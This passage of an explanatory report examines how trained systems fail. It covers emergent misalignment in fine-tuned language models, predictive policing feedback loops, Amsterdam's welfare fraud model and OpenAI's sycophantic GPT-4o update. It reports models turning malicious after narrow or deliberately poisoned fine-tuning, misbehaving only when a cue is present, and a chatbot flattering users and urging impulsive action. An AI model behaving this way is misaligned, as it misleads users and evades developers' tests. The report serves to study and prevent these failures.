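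Training in good behaviour also seems to have effects beyond the areas it covers. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an OpenAI model. The model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 evaluations, and training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other areas. The model also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than one trained without reinforcement learning, but some of that resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training in these traits.

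### Do the results apply to commercial models?

Sceptics object to the measurements as well as the data. Many studies rely on a handful of questions and an AI judge. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 data sets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict practical harm.

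They reply that companies commonly fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and that an attacker could supply harmful data on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues add that dilution, which is normal in commercial training, may leave the behaviour in place but visible only when a cue is present. These are good reasons to test, but they don't show how often a commercial model becomes broadly malicious by accident, and there is still little evidence that this happens. The goblin case is much better evidence for the more modest claim that a reward meant for one setting can change a commercial model's behaviour in others.

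### What developers could have tested for

Before 2025, a developer who had fine-tuned a model on code had little reason to test it on unrelated subjects such as marriage. The researchers found the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), and experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict it. Any developer can now inexpensively ask a fine-tuned model the eight questions, with and without cues from the training data.

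Monitoring internal features could give earlier warning. Using only the training examples, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona among the 100 features that had changed most. But Wang and colleagues already knew what they were looking for, and someone would still have had to read through those features and recognise the important one.

Nobody had thought to count mentions of goblins before release either. OpenAI could easily measure them once users had complained about the chatbot's manner and a safety researcher had asked colleagues to include the two words in a check. The educational control is a harder case, because the researchers had tested that model specifically for misalignment and had already noticed that coding formats made misalignment worse in other models. They still missed a problem that a test with a classroom cue revealed more than a year later.

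## Predictive policing and data shaped by earlier decisions

Predictive policing can create a feedback loop. Software predicts where crime will happen, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find go into the data for later predictions. A similar loop helped spread mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses, as text from one model became training data for the next.

The best-known product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011. It was renamed Geolitica in 2021. Between 2018 and 2021, more than one in 33 US residents were potentially subject to patrol decisions it directed, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

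PredPol predicts places, not people. It lists boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block, where it expects the most crime in a given shift. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula, which treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks:

predicted rate in an area = μ + the sum of θωe^(−ωt) over past crimes there.

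Here μ is the area's background rate and t is the time since each past crime. θ is the number of further crimes each crime is expected to trigger, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. The formula does not use race, and the company presented this omission as a safeguard for civil rights.

### Why recorded crime depends on where police look

Police usually learn of a crime when someone reports it or an officer comes across it. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, and residents who distrust the police may report less. Recorded crime is therefore a proxy for actual crime, and its accuracy varies by district.

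Drug offences show how large the distortion can be, because health surveys estimate drug use separately from police records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Ensign and colleagues compared two regions from the same data. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one and 7 in the other (87 to 1), while the estimated rates of drug use were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day (about 1.6 to 1).

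### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues represent the feedback loop with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. They learn nothing about the other district that day.

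Suppose the police send out 1,000 patrols a month and divide them between two districts, A and B, in proportion to the crimes that patrols found in each the month before. Each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in either district, but A starts with 600 patrols because of past habits. Those patrols find 60 crimes and the 400 in B find 40, so the police again send 600 patrols to A. Their records will keep showing more crime in A, even though the two districts are identical.

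In the urn itself, chance shifts the mix of colours early on, and the mix then settles. The final share of each colour is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, A's final share averages 60 per cent, and about 19 runs in 20 end between 50 and 70 per cent.

Now suppose that patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, and the police start with 500 patrols in each. They find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so B gets 52.4 per cent of patrols the next month, which matches its share of the crime. But B now has both a higher crime rate and more patrols, so the difference counts twice in the following month's records, and B's share of patrols rises to 54.8 per cent. It reaches 76 per cent after a year, 91 per cent after two and 99 per cent after four.

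Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn also ends with all patrols in B, but the drift is much slower because the urn keeps every old record. With 50 balls of each colour at the start and 1,000 patrols a month, B's share would take more than five years to reach 60 per cent. The danger in practice therefore depends on how quickly the software discounts old records, and PredPol gives recent crimes more weight. When Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day and used Oakland's estimated drug-use rates, patrols converged on the busier of two regions over 1,000 simulated days, although its correct share was 56.7 per cent.

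### Correcting for patrols and adding public reports

The correction is to discard a share of the crimes patrols find in each district equal to that district's share of patrols. Suppose district A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, district B gets the other 100, and one patrol in ten finds a crime in either district. Patrols then find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police discard 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, which leaves 9 from each and reflects the equal crime rates. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. The police can filter the data this way without changing the prediction software, but they must know where patrols went.

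Public reports of crime also weaken the feedback loop, because residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. The table shows district B's long-run share of patrols in two pairs of districts, calculated with Ensign and colleagues' formula.

| Crime rates in A and B | B's correct share | Patrol finds only | Reports have 10% of the weight | Reports have 50% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
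| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 91.1% | 73.2% |

Reports never remove the error completely, but the error is small when reports have half the weight and the districts are similar. The feedback loop should therefore matter more for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report. Ensign and colleagues can remove the remaining error by filtering only the crimes patrols find and giving full weight to reports from the district the officer didn't visit.

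All of this assumes that people report crimes at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues that used reporting rates from the districts of Bogotá. Districts where victims reported crimes at lower rates got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had, and correcting for patrols would not fix this.

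### When retraining settles

Other predictions can change outcomes too. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of such cases. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ (a different θ from PredPol's). A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

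PR(θ) = the average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

One of their examples, with numbers added and the coin replaced by a loan, shows how the two can differ. Suppose 70 per cent of risky borrowers would default if the bank predicted a risk of 50 per cent, and each extra point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.2 points. For safe borrowers, the default rate would be 30 per cent at the same prediction, and each point less of predicted risk lowers it by 0.2 points. The bank first predicts 70 per cent for the risky group, and 74 per cent default. It retrains and predicts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. The model becomes stable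 when its predictions for this group reach 75 per cent, where they match the outcomes.

The optimal model predicts an 83.3 per cent default rate for the risky group, but only 76.7 per cent then default. Although it overstates the risk, its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because using it makes outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. It is optimal only in the sense that it minimises prediction error, and more of the risky borrowers default under it than under the stable model.

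Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change with the data or the parameters, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a constant factor. In the loan example, the gap falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal models are close under related conditions. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that in general a stable model can be far from optimal.

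If the data change too much in response to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, patrols might prevent every crime in the place they visit. The model predicts crime there, so officers go and record none. The retrained model then predicts no crime, the officers leave, and crime returns. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example, retraining alternates in the same way forever.

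In the monthly example with equal crime rates, every split, including 60:40, is stable because it correctly predicts where patrols will find crime. Retraining the model, as developers often do when its data change, would reproduce whatever imbalance the police started with.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac used Oakland's drug records to run PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. In a second run, they assumed that extra patrols would find 20 per cent more crime in the flagged places and added those crimes to the data. The added crimes widened the gap in predicted crime between flagged and unflagged places.

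The simulation shows that the algorithm can reproduce and amplify a bias in its data, but not that this happened in Oakland. The city's police turned the software down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. The 20 per cent figure was an assumption, and the survey-based estimates placed drug use where users lived, which may not be where they took drugs. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. She adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on knowing where people use drugs.

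A stronger objection is that PredPol was mainly for crimes such as burglary, for which most of the data comes from public reports, while drug crime is close to the worst case in the urn model. But some police departments did use the software to predict drug crime. In Piscataway, New Jersey, PredPol made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences, according to The Markup (2021).

### Audits of real predictions

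The Piscataway figure comes from an analysis by The Markup and Gizmodo, which matched more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties to census data. Journalists had found the predictions on an unsecured server. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods that PredPol targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an average of five assaults a day over 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions.

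The audit used the software's real predictions, so it is better evidence than a simulation for where the software directed police. It is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because the journalists could rarely find out whether officers went to the predicted areas. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to less than 2 per cent of predictions, though the records may have been incomplete. Across 11 departments, arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. If officers mostly ignored the predictions, the software could hardly have caused a feedback loop. The audit also could not separate biased records from real differences in crime, because it had no independent measure of crime.

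Patrols also make accuracy hard to measure. If officers visit a box the software has flagged and no crime occurs, either the prediction was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the journalists therefore excluded boxes that officers had visited, which they could do only for Plainfield. Sankin and Mattu, in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions there, or under half a per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Any single block will have no reported crime on most shifts, so judging the software fairly would require comparing this figure with the rate for boxes chosen at random or by an experienced officer.

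### The Los Angeles randomised trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, the Los Angeles police compared an algorithm's crime maps with those of human analysts. Every day in each of three police divisions, the algorithm and an analyst each drew up a map of 20 boxes covering burglary, car theft and theft from cars. A random draw decided which map officers got, and they didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it.

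In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were similar or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the boxes the algorithm chose also had more reported crime, and so more opportunities for arrest. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 per cent on algorithm days compared with 14.9 per cent on the others. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but their study has an advantage over the audits because it randomised the days, so the two kinds of day should otherwise have been alike.

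The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested in the short run. It cannot show that either method was fair, because the analysts may have had the same biases. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they counted arrests, not stops or searches.

The trial's design made a feedback loop especially hard to detect. Officers in the same divisions used the algorithm's maps on some days and the analyst's on others, so crimes they found on either kind of day could influence both sets of maps. A loop that slowly skewed the records could have affected both groups of days equally. Testing for it would require keeping some districts on each method for months or years and comparing how their patrols and records changed.

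### What a simulation could have revealed before release

PredPol's developers could have simulated the feedback loop before selling the software. Besides the algorithm, Lum and Isaac later needed only public data and a rule for how patrols add crimes to the record to simulate it. A simulation would have shown which types of crime were most vulnerable to it and whether filtering the records helped. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol for a year using 180 days of past records, its predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct rates. When the records were filtered, the predictions fluctuated around the correct rates.

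A team led by one of PredPol's founders later simulated patrols in Indianapolis, in a study published in 2018. According to The Markup, the team found that Latino residents would have been patrolled two to four times as much as white residents. It also found a way to reduce the gap, with some loss of accuracy. PredPol did not adopt the change, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims, and did not send the study to its police customers.

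Simulations can also show that assumptions about the direction of bias are wrong. Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where crimes clustered over the past month or year. They simulated 300 days under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Of the methods compared, PredPol put officers near the largest share of crimes in seven combinations, and had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But its patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods in all eight, compared with six for the one-month maps and three for the one-year maps.

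PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the researchers used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when they used all crimes. A city that tested only one of these data sets could easily have been wrong about the other.

The Baltimore simulation treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, and assumed that people in every neighbourhood reported 40 per cent of them. It could therefore show how a feedback loop would develop from the existing records, but not how biased those records already were. It also left out any deterrent effect of patrols. To learn how officers respond to predictions in practice, a city would need a pilot that logged their visits.

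### Police forces and lawmakers in 2025 and 2026

In a 2014 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, reported by Motherboard, 38 per cent of the US departments surveyed said they already used predictive policing, and 70 per cent expected to introduce it within two to five years. By the time The Markup asked for records, many of PredPol's customers had stopped using its software. Other forces have continued to use predictive tools. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore's police have used them since around 2018 without first studying their long-term effects in the city, and recommend simulations before any further use.

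Some agencies now apply prediction to people. US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026. If the results of those stops feed later predictions, the urn problem applies again, because police can find contraband only in the cars they search. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes British forces' plans to pool intelligence nationally and analyse it with AI, though this is not strictly crime forecasting.

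Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not generally cover systems that forecast where crime will happen, such as PredPol.

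## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, assessed in advance and then piloted

Amsterdam spent about four years on a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Before using it on live applications, the city tested it for bias, corrected it, and asked outside experts and welfare recipients for advice. The city then piloted the model in 2023 and abandoned the project because it was unhappy with the results.

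Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city staff. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, although the overall results were the same.

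### What the city wanted to improve

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

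The city began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first selection. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

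Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on such records could pick up caseworkers' past biases.

The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a person's score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further checks.

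### Checks and advice before the pilot

The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Staff received training and written instructions not to trust the model too much.

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, opposed the plan. City staff first presented it to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years into the work. They responded to the council's criticism by using fewer variables and removing age, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

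In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the cases it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model on four common measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
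| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on efficiency.

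Even if the false positive share, the city's measure, had been equal for both groups, their false positive rates would have differed. The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the share of the group that did not deserve investigation, which was 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, based on the figures above. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, the false positive rates would have been 28 and 37 per cent respectively. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have been about a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

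When groups differ in the share of people who deserve investigation, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy every measure of bias at once. Lighthouse goes further and says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That is too strong as a general rule, because a poor model can often be improved on several measures at once.

The city then corrected the model by reweighting its training cases. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This removed most of the gap by nationality. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

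Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate informally advising the city, objected that balancing two large groups does not guarantee balance for smaller groups within them, such as women with a migration background. The city went ahead. In the *Researchworthiness* entry of the public Algorithm Register, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected cases better than staff did.

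### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. An enforcement officer checked each application the model flagged. If the officer agreed with the flag, a second employee investigated the application and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them. The share that turned up something worth investigating was about the same as when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The pattern of wrongful flags also reversed.

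| Selection method | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| Original model | Non-Dutch 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men still more likely |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants more likely | Women 22% more likely |

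The city's summary on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The summary gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse had the counts from the pilot, so the journalists' account of performance seems more reliable.

Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human review alongside the model. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. The register entry fits Lighthouse's version better because it describes officers checking the model's labels and mentions no separate first screening.

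Without a separate screening, any comparison with caseworkers relies on results from an earlier period. The city could have avoided this by randomly sending some applications to the model and the rest to caseworkers, much as Los Angeles randomised its crime maps. It would also have needed to investigate a random sample of the applications that neither had flagged, to learn how many real errors each missed.

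### Why the correction did not last

The extra investigations are the easier failure to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose a model learns from data in which half the cases deserve investigation, and then scores applications of which only 7 per cent do. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. In the live applications, the odds are

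1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a true probability of 56 per cent, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. The real model may not have been so neatly calibrated, but Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was probably too low.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a tool that US courts use to assess defendants before trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

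Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but not necessarily removed the new bias. Reweighting can make a model's results balanced on old data but unbalanced on new applications, as an invented example shows. A city has files on 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants. The model divides them into three types and flags any type in which at least half the cases deserved investigation.

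| Type of application | Western: deserved it / did not | Non-Western: deserved it / did not | Share that deserved it | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several recent addresses | 200 / 100 | 480 / 200 | 69% | 66% |
| Recent drop in savings | 140 / 150 | 40 / 50 | 47% | 53% |
| Neither | 60 / 350 | 80 / 150 | 22% | 23% |

At first the model flags only people with several addresses, so it wrongly flags 100 Western and 200 non-Western applicants. In the files, 400 Western and 600 non-Western applicants deserved investigation. To make these cases count as 500 in each group, the developers multiply Western cases that deserved investigation by 1.25 (500/400) and Western cases that did not by 0.83 (500/600). They swap the two weights for non-Western cases.

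The drop in savings now looks more suspicious because it occurs mostly in the Western group. After weighting, it accounts for 208 cases that deserved investigation and 188 that did not, which puts it over the threshold. The model now flags both types and wrongly flags 250 people in each group, so the correction has worked on the old files.

Suppose many non-Western applicants had several addresses that year only because they were moving between temporary homes, and that this has since stopped. Among the next 1,000 applicants in each group, 60 have several addresses but nothing to investigate. Another 90 Western and 30 non-Western applicants have a drop in savings but nothing to investigate. The reweighted model wrongly flags all of these people, 150 Western and 90 non-Western applicants. The original model would have wrongly flagged 60 in each group.

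Lighthouse could not establish why the bias reversed in Amsterdam. Reweighting is unlikely to fully explain it, because the gender gap also reversed and the city had not corrected for gender. After reweighting, the model still wrongly flagged men more often on the older data. Something else probably changed between the test and the pilot, such as the mix of applicants or how staff judged them. For example, if investigators more readily confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those flags would have counted as wrong.

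Chance may also explain some of the change. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have had a margin of error of about 3 points. Detecting a gap that size reliably would take roughly four times as many applications. If the rates had been 20 and 24.4 per cent, the gap would have been just outside its margin of error. So the city reasonably described the bias analysis as inconclusive, even though the journalists are right about which groups the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot.

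### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement, which looks sensible given the arithmetic above. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable, and that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify it.

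Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He told the city council afterwards that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Earlier Dutch scandals help explain this caution. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and pushed some families into poverty. The practice became public in 2019, and the government resigned in 2021. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites this as an example of a system in which people were accused without a proper chance to appeal, a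 fault that comparing error rates between groups would not reveal.

Rotterdam had used a welfare fraud model since 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the model ranked recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. It led to investigations of hundreds of people a year. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. In both cases, serious scrutiny came only after years of use, whereas Amsterdam had doubts after 1,600 applications.

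### The case against building it at all

The Participation Council objected to the experiment regardless of the pilot's results. In its 2022 letter, it argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said everyone on the council had been against the experiment. De Zwart suggested the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

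Wang and colleagues make a more general argument against what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses a machine-learning model's prediction about a person's future to make decisions about that person. They examined eight such systems in detail, including the US health-care algorithm that predicted cost, and found seven recurring flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix. For example, a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision, the predicted outcome often does not match the real goal, and giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid these flaws.

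Several of the flaws apply to Smart Check. Its label was a doubtful proxy for a serious error in an application, its training data did not resemble live applications, and its treatment of groups was unstable. But Smart Check only partly fits the paper's definition. It estimated whether an application already contained an error, which investigators could check, so the argument that nobody can predict the course of a person's life is weaker here. The model also did not refuse anyone benefits on its own.

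Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) does not depend on that distinction, because it defines risk profiling more broadly, as any assessment of how likely people are to break a rule. It recommends banning the practice in social security, policing and migration. It objects that authorities end up investigating people because they resemble past offenders, without concrete evidence about their own conduct. On this view, reweighting could never have been enough, because it changes which people are suspected but not the reason for suspecting them.

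The city's best reply is that it already investigated people on suspicion, and that caseworkers were biased too. Its staff had measured this bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. In October 2023, the city wrote to its auditors that giving up algorithms entirely would be neither possible nor desirable, because it would ignore their benefits (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). A model that actually sent fewer people to investigators would have spared some people a distressing experience.

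This reply addresses the charge that the city was introducing suspicion where there had been none, but not the council's complaint about the existing system, which van der Vliet said the council had always considered discriminatory. The council wanted a less distrustful welfare office, and choosing more accurately whom to distrust would do little to achieve that. The city's tests could show whether Smart Check selected people better than caseworkers did, but how much suspicion welfare applicants should face is a political question. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked.

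### A failed model and a useful pilot

Smart Check failed, but the pilot mostly served its purpose. It showed that results from old applications did not carry over to new ones, and the city acted on this before expanding the system. The project cost €535,000 and led to some needless investigations, though the harm was small compared with that of the childcare scandal.

The city could probably have learned much of this without affecting any applicants. It appears to have checked the reweighted model on the same older applications that had revealed the original bias. If it had run the model on new applications in early 2023 without acting on the results, it would have seen that the model flagged too many people. Re-examining the flagged cases, as the city had done the year before, might also have exposed the new bias.

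The city's standard for continuing was also badly chosen. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the project ended because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". No pilot could have met that condition, and the caseworkers didn't meet it either. A better rule would have set in advance how large a gap between groups was acceptable, how many applications were needed to measure it, and how the model had to compare with caseworkers over the same months.

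Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that by stopping, the city also chose to return to a process it knew was biased. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

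## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and users in distress

Amsterdam dropped its model after its pilot went badly. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who liked it, so the company released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic.

Sycophancy means flattery and undue agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

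### What changed in training

OpenAI makes each update by fine-tuning a pretrained model and then applying reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. These signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behaviour) and whether users like it. How heavily OpenAI weights each signal affects how the model behaves.

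The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In its shorter account, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account is more useful because it gives a mechanism, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company did not disclose the weights of the signals in either account, or report what happened when it removed the changes one at a time.

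### Why approval is a poor measure of help

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help people, and user approval is a proxy for that. It's a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users rate an answer soon after reading it, often before they can know whether the advice was good, and some will give a thumbs-down because the answer told them they were mistaken.

Suppose someone plans to leave a job and open a café, and asks ChatGPT about the plan. ChatGPT could give a flattering answer that praises the person's courage, or a careful one that points out that the rent is higher than the expected takings. The primary reward signal is 0.8 for the careful answer and 0.4 for the flattering one. Among users, 60 per cent would approve of the careful answer and 90 per cent of the flattering one. The developer is considering three changes, each of which adds half the approval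 rate to the reward. All these numbers are invented.

| Changes included | Reward for the careful answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Any one | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Any two | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| All three | 1.70 | 1.75 |

If a developer tests each change separately, the careful answer scores comfortably higher than the flattering one. With all three changes together, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes answers like it more common. The would-be café owner may be counted as a satisfied user even if they lose their savings. OpenAI's real changes were of different kinds, so the example shows only how changes that look safe individually can together change which answer scores higher.

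The health-care algorithm only predicted its proxy, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's answers to raise the proxy. If some answers win approval without helping, training will tend to make them more common.

### Why the tests missed it

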